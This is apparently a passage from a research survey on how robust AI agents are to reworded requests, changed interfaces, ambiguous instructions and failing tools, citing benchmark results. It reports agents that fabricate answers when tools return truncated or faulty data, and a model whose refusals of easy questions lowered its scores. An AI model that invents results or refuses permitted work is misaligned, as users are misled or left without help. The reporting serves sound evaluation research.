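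Paired counts also help compare two systems under the same perturbation. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares robot controllers trained by a new method with baselines on the same 1,506 tasks. When the camera moved, one new controller solved 71 tasks that its baseline failed, and the baseline solved 9 that the new one failed. For a second pair, built on a different underlying model, the counts were 31 and 28. Chance could easily explain the difference in the second pair, but the difference in the first is far too large for that.

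### Rewording hurts more than renamed fields

On GAIA, the 15 agents' ratios for reworded questions range from 0.66 to 1.00, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page. For changed interfaces, the ratios range only from 0.91 to 1.00, and eight agents score 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that rewording distinguishes between the models, while robustness to interface changes is largely at its maximum.

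Rewording tasks can greatly reduce even a good agent's accuracy. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA has a wording ratio of 0.77, which implies that its accuracy falls from 68.5% to about 53%. The five lowest ratios all belong to agents with accuracy below 50%. The least accurate agent answers only about 21 of the 165 questions correctly, so seven fewer correct answers are enough to give it a ratio of 0.66.

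Most of the newer models coped well with rewording on τ-bench. The researchers attribute this to an airline agent having few valid actions to choose from, which limits the damage from a slight misreading, whereas on GAIA a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search. Grading may also contribute, because GAIA questions often specify the form of the answer, and a casual rewording that blurs this instruction could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

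The interface changes were narrow. On τ-bench, the researchers changed names such as "flight_number" to "flightNumber", wrote 14:00 as 2:00 PM, capitalised status values and wrapped each response in an extra layer. The software translated the renamed parameters back before carrying out a call, so the booking system never changed. On GAIA, some of the interface changes were changes of wording, such as putting the question in lower case and adding "please" and "thank you". The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test reorganised databases, new versions of tools or shifting document layouts. The main results exclude their harshest setting, which used abbreviated names and flattened records.

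Even these mild changes hurt some agents. One agent has an interface ratio of 0.82 on the dashboard of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which averages the two benchmarks. Since every agent's ratio on GAIA was at least 0.91, this agent's ratio on τ-bench can be at most about 0.73. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a ratio of 1.00 for wording but 0.92 for the interface, the reverse of the general pattern. However, the drop is only about six percentage points, which is less than two tasks in a set of 26.

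The researchers rewrote requests with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, but changed interfaces only moderately. The contrast between the two results depends on the size of these changes, which have no natural common scale, so it doesn't show that agents generally handle new interfaces better than new phrasings.

### Close variants of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models with both reworded and repeated questions. Its 544 questions are ones that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture. The answer may differ between variants, but the reasoning should stay the same. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times, allowing no tools and only one reply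 per attempt, so the results apply to the models that agents rely on rather than to agents themselves.

For a family in which the model answers question j correctly c_j times out of six, the main score is

family pass^4 = product over the four questions of C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4)

This score estimates the chance that four runs of each of the family's four questions, 16 in all, would all be right. If the model runs each question six times and makes one error in the 24 runs, the score drops from 1 to 5/15, or 0.33.

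The best five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but their family scores averaged 86%. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a family score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on families, and refusals to answer accounted for 4.4 points of its shortfall. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the missing family score came from questions that a model failed all six times and half from questions on which its answers varied.

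Most of the drop from 97% to 86% occurs because small error rates add up over 16 answers. More surprisingly, a failure on one question was a weak predictor of failures on the others in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5%, close to the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions were independent. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had errors on just one question, whereas a model that lacked the skill would presumably have failed several.

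However, different models tended to fail the same variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same spatial question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three questions combined. That variant was probably harder for current models in some way its writers hadn't noticed. The variants may therefore differ in difficulty as well as in surface detail, and part of the family gap may be due to that difference.

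Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model in a panel had failed, so the scores aren't estimates of error rates on everyday requests. The scores don't show that people are more reliable either, because nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated attempts. Human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single attempt. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 such questions right in a row only about 21% of the time.

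Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to reduce them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. This limitation matters for agents that operate software by looking at screenshots.

### Redesigned apps and pages

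Machine learning researchers have long tested systems under deliberately different conditions. ImageNet-C added blur and noise to photographs, and WILDS tested models on data from new hospitals, regions and periods. Agents act as well as classify, so researchers now vary the whole environment they act in.

*OpenApps* (2025) generates versions of simulated apps that differ in appearance and content, and measures how often agents complete tasks in each. The success rate of Kimi-VL, an open-weight model, ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the version. Success varied more across versions than across repeated runs of the same version, so a test in a single fixed app would have understated how unpredictable the agents were. The range runs from the worst version to the best and would tend to widen as more versions were added, so it doesn't show how much a typical redesign would change the success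 rate.

*Affora* (2026) built 60 common page components, first in plain HTML and then with eight widely used code libraries, keeping the task content and goals the same. Agents' success varied systematically with the library. A web team that switches libraries could therefore change an agent's success rate without meaning to change anything for users.

Interface changes can also help agents. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) redesigned interfaces to make the state of on-screen elements easier for agents to see. Success rose from 13% to 31% with the model Qwen3-VL and from 12% to 32% with OpenCUA. Each comparison used the same model before and after the redesign, so the gains came from the interface.

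These effects are far larger than Princeton's, but the agents were also much weaker at their tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from bigger changes and how much from weaker models. Testing the strongest current agents on the *OpenApps* variations would help settle this.

### Coding tasks newer than the training data

Benchmarks for coding agents commonly use real bug reports from public software projects. The agent writes a fix, and tests check whether it works. Once a report and its solution are online, they can enter the training data of later models. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) cites evidence that models could name the file containing the bug 76% of the time without seeing how the project was organised. An agent with that advantage might do much worse on new bugs.

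A natural way to test whether leaked solutions raise a model's scores is to compare its success on bugs fixed before and after its release. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) did this for LLVM, a widely used set of tools for turning source code into programs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the later bugs with both scaffolds tested. But when experts reviewed the fixes that had passed the tests with one scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, they rejected all of them. With the other scaffold, the models' success still looked higher on later bugs, though the researchers suggest that these may have included fewer difficult ones. They conclude that leaked solutions had no substantial effect, but the evidence for this is thin.

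This kind of comparison is weaker than a perturbation test because it isn't paired. Last year's bug and this year's bug are different tasks, so a change in the success rate could reflect memorised solutions, difficulty or faulty tests. Faulty tests are common. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 tasks, in February 2026 after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, although *SWE-Cycle* reports flaws in nearly 60% of the benchmark's tests.

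In July OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, after an audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) then repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. With that many defects, a gap of a few percentage points between old and new tasks is weak evidence about robustness.

### Robots with moved cameras and changed lighting

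Robot controllers offer the most detailed evidence on larger shifts. The newest ones build on models similar to those in tool-calling agents, but they turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) perturbs a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), each of the 10,030 variants in *LIBERO-Plus* changes one of seven things: the camera, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout of objects. Under the official protocol, the controller trains only on the standard tasks.

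In *RoboSeed* (2026), a controller called ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of runs on the standard tasks and 80.03% on the variants, a robustness ratio of 0.83. Most of the drop came from particular changes. ABot-M0 succeeded 94.9% of the time under new lighting, but only 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% from a new starting position. Success also depends on the size of the change, and the controller in *Leap-VLA* (2026) fell from 80.4% on the mildest variants to 53.3% on the most severe.

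Controllers with similar totals can have quite different weaknesses, as a comparison with *ΔWAM* (2026) and *E0.5* (2026) shows. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Controller | All variants | Moved camera | New starting position | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 |
| ABot-M0 | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 |
| *ΔWAM* | 87.8 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 |
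| *E0.5* | 88.8 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 98.5 |

ΔWAM and E0.5 differ by one point in overall score but by more than 23 points when the camera moves. Leap-VLA has the lowest overall score but does better than two of the others when the camera moves. The overall score also depends on the benchmark's mix of 1,599 camera variants, 1,142 lighting variants and other changes, in proportions that no real workplace will match.

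A buyer should therefore weight the success rate under each change by how often that change is likely to occur. ΔWAM would be the better choice for a factory with fixed cameras and robot arms that start in varying positions, and E0.5 for a warehouse where people often bump the cameras. The airline could weight its refund agent's results the same way, using its logs to estimate how often passengers write in fragments and how often its supplier renames a field.

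## Ambiguous and incomplete requests

Unlike a reworded request, which still has one correct result, an ambiguous request does not specify a single correct action. A good agent may have to ask a clarifying question, and a test that compares only final bookings would count that as a failure.

### Kinds of ambiguity

A request with a *missing parameter* omits a fact that the task needs. "Please move me to another flight" gives no date, and no airline record contains the date the passenger has in mind. A request with *several readings* seems complete but could mean different actions. For a return booking, "Cancel my flight" could mean the outbound flight, the return flight or both. A request with a *contradiction* includes things that can't all happen, such as "Cancel the whole booking but keep my return seat". A request with a *false premise* is based on something untrue. For example, a passenger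 with a basic ticket asks for a refund and says the airline cancelled her flight, but the flight is on schedule.

The text of a request alone often doesn't show whether it is ambiguous, incomplete or based on a false premise. "Cancel my flight" is clear if the booking holds only one flight, but if the request rests on a false premise, the agent can't detect it until it checks the flight's status. Researchers also classify these problems differently. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes requests with several valid readings from requests that lack essential information, and tests agents only on the latter. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) lists contradictory instructions separately from ambiguous ones.

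### Acting, asking or declining

Faced with an unclear request, the agent can act on its best guess, ask the passenger, or decline and pass the case to staff. Suppose "Cancel my flight" has a 70% chance of meaning the outbound flight and a 30% chance of meaning both flights. A wrong cancellation costs 100, and a question costs 5 in delay and annoyance. If p is the probability of the likeliest reading, L the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of a question, then

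expected loss of acting = (1 − p) × L = 0.30 × 100 = 30

expected loss of asking = c = 5

Asking has the lowest expected loss, provided the passenger gives a clear answer. If her earlier messages had made the first reading 97% likely, acting would have an expected loss of 3 and would be the best option. Acting and asking break even when the first reading has a probability of 1 − c/L, or 95%. Declining takes up a staff member's time, a loss of, say, 20, so it is worse than asking in both cases. It becomes the best option if the passenger has stopped replying and the agent's best guess has more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

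The break-even point depends on the stakes. If a wrong action cost 10 instead of 100, the agent should ask only when its best guess was less than 50% likely. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore had agents estimate what each question was worth:

value of a question = expected value of the decision after the answer − value of the best decision now

The agent asks a clarifying question when the value of asking exceeds the cost. For "Cancel my flight", the value is 30 and the cost is 5, so the agent asks. In a comparison with several other rules, including asking whenever the model's stated confidence fell below a fixed threshold, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost.

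A question can reduce uncertainty without being worth asking. If a passenger has a flexible ticket, finding out why she is cancelling doesn't change the refund. Asking is also less useful when a mistake can be corrected. If the airline could undo a wrong cancellation at a cost of 10, acting on the 70% reading would have an expected loss of only 3, and the agent should go ahead. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that takes both considerations into account. When it planned household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions at higher levels of reasoning effort.

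### Why tests need paired tasks

An agent can err by acting when it should ask for clarification or by asking when it should act. To measure both errors, a benchmark needs clear and unclear versions of the same task. An agent that always asked would get a perfect score on a benchmark of only unclear requests, though it would be useless in practice, and a benchmark of only clear requests couldn't distinguish an agent that never asks from one that knows when to.

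*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one version of each task. The other version has a single change to the request, the tools or the data that makes it wrong to act, so the agent must refuse or ask. The agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score 0. An agent that acts at random with probability q succeeds on q(1 − q) of the pairs, or at most 25%.

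The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. The models averaged 80.6% on tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% on tasks they should not have. Average paired scores were 51% for missing parameters, 39% for ambiguous actions, 33% for conflicting constraints and 28% for conflicting evidence, the category closest to a false premise. In one conflicting-evidence task, the user describes a document as the approved 2024 draft, but an official registry lists the 2025 version as approved.

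Agents sometimes noticed a problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Among failures in which the problem emerged during the run, 74% occurred after a tool had returned the evidence, so more searching would not have prevented them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) likewise concludes that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so their scores don't show how consistently a model holds back from acting. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

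### What missing information costs

Pu and colleagues measured how much asking can recover. They took tasks that agents could complete or nearly complete, and removed information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context. They then ran agents on each altered task several times to see whether the agents always failed, always succeeded or got varying results. The final set has 285 altered tasks. The researchers tested agents with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that had the missing information. The table shows how often at least one of three runs succeeded, for tasks that involve many different tools (MCP-Atlas) and for coding tasks (SWE-Bench Pro):

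| Tasks and model | Cannot ask | Can ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Half the MCP-Atlas tasks were chosen because agents always failed them, so the first column of results is a poor guide to how often real omissions make agents fail. The gains from asking are more informative. They were only 4 to 7 percentage points on a third set of tasks, simulated office work that the agents often failed even with full instructions.

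Agents also responded to what they were told about the user's time. Over 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions under the standard instructions but 124 when the instructions described the user as very busy, and the gain in its partial-credit score fell from 23.3 points to 16.7. Vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out entirely, because a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, while a complete gap sometimes alerted them that something was missing.

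Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, compared a clear version of 48 tasks with six unclear versions of each. They combined five models with four scaffolds and ran every combination three times, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and obeyed its constraints:

| What is unclear | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
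| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An unclear goal usually stops the work, which makes the problem visible, but an agent given an unclear constraint can finish the task while breaking a rule. For example, the airline's agent might pay a large refund because nobody mentioned that refunds above €500 need a supervisor's approval. The score of zero is harsh because the graders applied rules that the request had left out, so it measures the damage from the omission more than any fault in the agents.

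No user replied to the agents' questions in this study, so some of the failures were runs in which an agent had sensibly stopped to ask. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's success rate on the clear version. If an agent asks in 30% of its runs, fails all of those, and succeeds on 80% of clear runs, the estimated gain is 0.30 × 0.80, or 24 percentage points. They estimated that answers would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but by only about three points when a constraint was unclear, because agents seldom ask for permission when they don't know they need it.

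### Changing the scaffold

The scaffold affects how often an agent asks. In the same study, agents using the NullClaw scaffold asked in 26.6% of the unclear runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three scaffolds. Whether that helps depends on the model. Switching from the OpenClaw scaffold to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on unclear tasks by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Results on clear tasks were also a poor guide to results on unclear ones, since the two GPT models ranked highest of the five on the clear versions and lowest on the unclear ones.

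Pu and colleagues tried four ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on the office tasks. The simplest had the highest overall success rate. With a scaffold that made it plan first, the model asked the most questions and did better when essential information was missing, but planning tended to hinder it on easier tasks. Liu and colleagues found that open-weight models were worse than closed ones at holding back, and changing the scaffold for four models did not remove the gap. An airline therefore has to test the model and scaffold together, on unclear requests as well as clear ones.

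### Incomplete bug reports

By September 2026, agents could solve 97% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026), but such benchmarks assume a sound description of the problem. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details such as error messages and software versions from these descriptions. Before a coding agent started work, a separate model could question a simulated user who had the full description.

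On 250 tasks, the agent solved 22.4% with details missing and no clarifying questions, and 41.6% with the full description. Questions from GPT-5 raised its success to 35.6%, at 5.1 questions per task. The researchers also trained a much smaller model, CLARITI, by rewarding questions that were new, specific, answerable and likely to matter. With CLARITI's questions, the agent solved 36.8%, which closed three-quarters of the gap between incomplete and full descriptions. That is only three more tasks than with GPT-5's questions, so CLARITI's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions, at 3.0 per task.

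For both models, the full description contained answers to only about 37% of the questions. A user can share an error log but probably doesn't know in what order the program's internal components run. When the researchers removed answerability from the training reward, success dropped to 24.4%, which they take as evidence that unanswerable questions harm the agent. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain the drop, and 24.4% is still slightly better than not asking at all.

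### Detecting ambiguity from samples

If a model interprets the same request several times and reaches different readings, the request may be ambiguous. A method called Intent-Sim samples eight readings and measures their spread by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples with reading i. The agent asks if H is above 0.5. If six samples take "Cancel my flight" to mean the outbound flight and two take it to mean both, H is 0.56 and the agent asks. If the samples split seven to one, H is 0.38 and it acts. (With base-2 logarithms, the same split gives 0.54 and the agent would ask, so anyone who reuses the threshold needs to know the base.) Comparing planned tool calls instead of readings works in the same way. Acting only when the samples agree is a form of selective prediction.

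Intent-Sim made little difference to GPT-5.4's performance in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar et al., 2026). The paper counted a conversation as clean if the model made no wrong assumption and asked no repeated or irrelevant question. On ambiguous factual questions, 29.6% of conversations were clean with Intent-Sim, compared with 31.8% without any special method. One possible reason is that a model that strongly favors one reading will produce it in all eight samples, however ambiguous the request. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports failures of this type, in which samples collapse to a single interpretation.

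Telling GPT-5.4 to ask about any ambiguity reduced wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation but increased repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83. With more precise instructions based on the observed mistakes, 39.5% of conversations were clean.

Samples can also disagree because the task is hard. To separate the two causes, a method called clarification ensembling generates several clarified versions of the request and samples solutions to each. Writing Y for the agent's action and C for the clarified version, the total entropy splits into two parts:

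H(Y) = I(Y; C) + H(Y | C)

The first part, the mutual information between action and version, measures uncertainty about the request. The second measures the uncertainty about the solution that remains once the request is clear. Suppose the versions are "cancel the outbound flight" and "cancel both flights", and they are equally likely. If the agent always carries out whichever version it gets, the total is 1 bit and all of it concerns the request, so asking the passenger would remove it. If instead the agent can't work out the fare rule, and approves or refuses with equal probability under both versions, the total is again 1 bit. The passenger can't help in this case, so the agent should check the rules or refer the case to staff.

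Sampling this much at every step takes a lot of compute. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, instead had the model output two numbers at each step: its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request. The agent asks a question when the second number passes a threshold. Matsnev scored this by F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were warranted with the share of unclear tasks on which it asked. On simulated household tasks, averaged over five models, F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. But half the tasks were unclear, so an agent that always asked would have an F1 of 0.67. Needless questions therefore lower F1 much less than they lower the score under paired scoring.

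### Training models to ask

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to question users on behalf of an agent. The reward for a question is the increase in the probability that the model gives to the user's true goal:

reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

(The researchers average this over the words of the goal.) If the passenger wants only the outbound flight cancelled, a good question raises the probability of that reading from 0.7 to 1, for a reward of 0.36. If she wants both cancelled, the probability rises from 0.3 to 1, for a reward of 1.20. The expected reward is 0.61, which equals the entropy of a 70–30 split. "How can I help?" would get no reward because the answer wouldn't distinguish the readings.

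The simulated user in training had to be strict. When it revealed the goal in reply to any question, however generic, the model could earn the reward without learning to ask good questions.

On τ-bench tasks with deliberately vague requests, the trained model raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model several times its size asked more than twice as often and slightly lowered success. Most of the gain came on the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, or fewer than three of the 50 tasks per agent. That set also has many known errors, so the result is encouraging but rather fragile. In a separate test, success peaked at a moderate limit on questions and then levelled off or fell.

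Knowing when to ask for clarification and knowing what to ask are separate skills. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) used a separate reward for each when training a model to answer questions about financial tables. The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Without the reward for when to ask, it did so on only 17% of the ambiguous ones. Without the reward for what to ask, it still asked often, but its answers afterwards were less accurate.

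Even the full version would annoy many users. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of every 100 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. Roughly three in five of these requests would be unnecessary. An airline using the model would have the same problem if most of its passengers wrote clearly.

### Simulated users answer too well

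Most of the measured gains from asking clarifying questions come from tests in which a language model plays the user, and these models behave differently from people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at the start and stayed polite when the agent made mistakes. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated customers with people from four countries on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulation overstated success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on the hardest.

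A simulated user can overstate an agent's success while understating the value of its questions. This happens when a simulated customer volunteers everything, because the agent then has no need to ask. The simulated users in the studies by Pu and colleagues and by Vijayvargiya and colleagues overstate the value of questions, because they withhold the missing fact until the agent asks and can then supply it from the original text. The gains in those studies are probably close to the most that questions could achieve. Huang and colleagues use no simulated user, but they assume that any question recovers all the missing information, which is even more generous.

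The ask-or-act calculation can allow for this. If a reply settles the matter with probability r, and otherwise the agent has to act on its original guess, then

expected loss of asking = c + (1 − r)(1 − p) × L

If the agent is 70% confident in its reading and replies help only 40% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 23, which is still lower than the 30 from acting. At 90% confidence, asking has an expected loss of 11 and acting 10, so the agent should act, whereas it should ask if replies were perfect. The objection is therefore strongest when the choice was already close, and weak when mistakes are serious and the request is unclear.

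Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, based their simulated users on real conversations between developers and coding agents, which made the users less cooperative. Across 341 software projects, exchanges with vague users were long and yielded little, and the models that asked the most effective questions did not always write the best specifications. Asking questions still improved the specifications and the resulting code.

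Better questions can also make replies easier to give and more useful. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* recommends offering the likely interpretations as options, while also allowing a free-form reply. The refund agent could ask, "Shall I cancel Friday's outbound flight, both flights, or something else?"

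## Noisy users and failing tools

Noise from tools tends to do more damage than noise from users, especially when a wrong answer looks plausible, because an agent can ask users what they meant but often has nobody to ask whether a tool's answer is right.

### How one fault spreads

Suppose the airline has cancelled Friday's flight, and the refund agent checks whether it is operating. The flight-status tool might return an error such as "service unavailable", a truncated record with no status field, or a wrong value, such as an hour-old entry that lists the flight as on schedule.

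An error shows that a fact is missing, so the agent can call the tool again, look for a cancellation notice in the booking record or pass the case to staff. The truncated record is riskier because the agent may not notice the gap, or may treat flights without a status as operating.

The wrong value looks like any other result, so the agent applies the fare rules correctly to a false fact. It refuses the refund, tells the passenger that her flight is operating and writes "not eligible" in the booking notes. If she contacts the airline again, the agent may read that note in its next run and treat it as confirmation. The error remains in the booking record, though the status tool may be working again by then.

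### Announced and silent faults

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how often agents notice each kind of fault. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system and a travel-booking service. Each faulty run contained one fault. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters came with an error message. The fourth kind of fault silently returned wrong content in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. A language model that didn't know which runs were faulty then judged whether the agent's next message treated the result as a problem.

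Agents reacted to 91.3% of the announced faults and 58.8% of the silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free runs in which the call had succeeded. If they would have raised the same complaints at that rate anyway, the share of silent faults they really noticed is

(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) = 0.44

The same correction gives 0.88 for announced faults. The difference matters more in long runs. If each call returns a fault with probability q and the agent notices it with probability d, then over n independent calls

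chance of at least one unnoticed fault = 1 − (1 − q(1 − d))^n

If 1% of tool calls had a fault and each run made 20 calls, an agent would miss at least one fault in 10.6% of runs if the faults were silent, and in 2.4% if they were announced. An instruction to check every result didn't help the two models Kraishan tried it on.

Missed faults changed the final state of the environment surprisingly little. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A run with a silent fault matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. The silent faults changed what the agent read but not the underlying data, so a wrong number often ended up in the agent's reply instead of the database. A wrong reply can still be costly, as Air Canada found when its chatbot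 misinformed a passenger about fares.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks using real files, databases and a local web server. Each task was designed with an alternative route to the answer. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, agents gave the correct answer 45.6% of the time, admitted failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time, and asserted something wrong or unsupported 17.3% of the time. In one run, a truncated file contained only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750.

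The type of fault made a large difference (figures in per cent):

| Fault | Does a retry work? | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | Never | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | Never | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Timeout | Half the time | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Resource not found | Never | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Login required | Never | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
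| Permission denied | Never | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

The 38.3% for truncated data is probably an underestimate, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool returned output that truncation couldn't degrade, such as a single row.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad data when it first arrives and builds on it. In 91% of the runs where truncated or malformed data reached the agent, it repeated the faulty call at most once. They also found that agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or never. This second comparison is weaker than it looks because truncated data never fails visibly, so the runs most prone to fabrication fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does.

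Agents can sometimes work around a lasting fault. They usually found another way to complete the task when a resource was missing, but almost never did when the system denied them permission. They may have taken the denial as an instruction to stop, which is often the right interpretation outside a test.

*When Tools Fail* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar title, also reports that agents recover 37% less often from silent faults, and attributes this to agents trusting corrupted outputs too much.

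### Ten kinds of noise

*AgentNoiseBench* covers noise from users as well as tools. It uses logs of real conversations between users and agents to identify kinds of noise that are both common and harmful. It illustrates them with a passenger who asks how many suitcases her reservation allows. The correct record lists an economy ticket with one bag.

| Source | Kind of noise | Example |
|---|---|---|
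| User | Ambiguous instruction | She doesn't say that she means her own reservation |
| User | Inconsistent instruction | She thinks the limit is either one or three |
| User | Redundant information | She asks the same question several times |
| User | Topic drift | She also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User | Boundary probing | She asks whether one bag over the limit would be acceptable |
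| Tool | Execution failure | The reservation system is unavailable |
| Tool | Incomplete response | The record lacks the cabin class |
| Tool | Erroneous output | The record lists first class and three bags |
| Tool | Misleading signal | A note says similar passengers often bring extra bags free |
| Tool | Redundant information | The record includes timestamps and log numbers |

A language model, G, generates the noise by rewriting what the user or tool sends. The researchers tune its instructions, θ, to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent, on condition that the task stays solvable:

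θ* = argmax over θ of damage(A_ref, G(x; θ)), subject to solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1

Here x is the original message and A_ref is the reference agent. The researchers then freeze the instructions and apply them to every model. The kinds of noise are natural, but the tuning selects harmful examples of each, so the results reflect performance under harmful noise more than under typical noise. The paper gives OpenAI's o3 as an example of a reference agent. If the researchers used o3, the tuning didn't hurt it especially badly, because under tool noise o3 lost a smaller share of its score on the customer-service tasks than any other model.

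The solvability condition is essential, since an agent can't be judged by its failure on an impossible task. The condition is hard to guarantee. A record that wrongly lists three bags looks normal on its own, so an agent can correct it only if a second call or another source gives the true number. The paper doesn't explain how often noise was injected or whether repeating a call returns a clean result.

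The benchmark also has a strict success rule. A run counts only if the final outcome is correct and every step stays valid:

success = outcome correct × step 1 valid × step 2 valid × … × step T valid

Each term is 1 or 0, so a single invalid step fails the run. This rule excludes lucky guesses, but it is demanding. If each of ten steps has an independent 98% chance of being valid, about 18% of runs fail even when all the outcomes are right. The main results are average success rates over four runs per task, and it is unclear whether they were calculated with this rule.

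### What the noise costs

The researchers tested 24 models on customer service (τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench), deliveries and in-store services (VitaBench), and search questions. They report an average relative drop in accuracy of 20.8%. Averaging the results in their table gives a drop of about 10 percentage points.

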